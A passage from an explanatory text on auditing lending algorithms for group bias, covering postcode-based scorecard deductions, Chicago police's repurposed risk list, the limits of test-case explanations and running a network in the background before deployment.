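A scorecard is much less help in finding group bias. A line that deducts 20 points for certain postcodes may affect the two groups equally or very unequally, depending on where their members live, which the scorecard doesn't show. The lender therefore needs an audit whichever model it uses. If the audit found a gap and the case went to court, the applicants might also have to show that the lender could have met its aims with less harm to their group. Selbst and Barocas point out that records of the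 alternatives the model's developers considered would give the applicants a place to start.

An overview can describe a purpose that the organisation later abandons. Selbst and Barocas give the example of a list that Chicago's police used to predict which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding to offer these people more social services, but in the end it only targeted them for surveillance. The predictions could have been equally accurate for either purpose. An auditor would have had to look at what officials did with the list to discover the change.

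Before release, the lender has no real refusals to examine, so it has to rely on test cases. Explanations of individual test results can help, since researchers used one to discover that a model was relying on the snow behind wolves. But Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite research suggesting that such explanations may miss misleading patterns that nobody already suspects. Experts could read every line of a scorecard before anyone used it. If the lender preferred the network, it could run the network in the background for several months while staff kept making the decisions. Staff could then investigate the applications where the network's decisions differed from theirs before it refused anyone.
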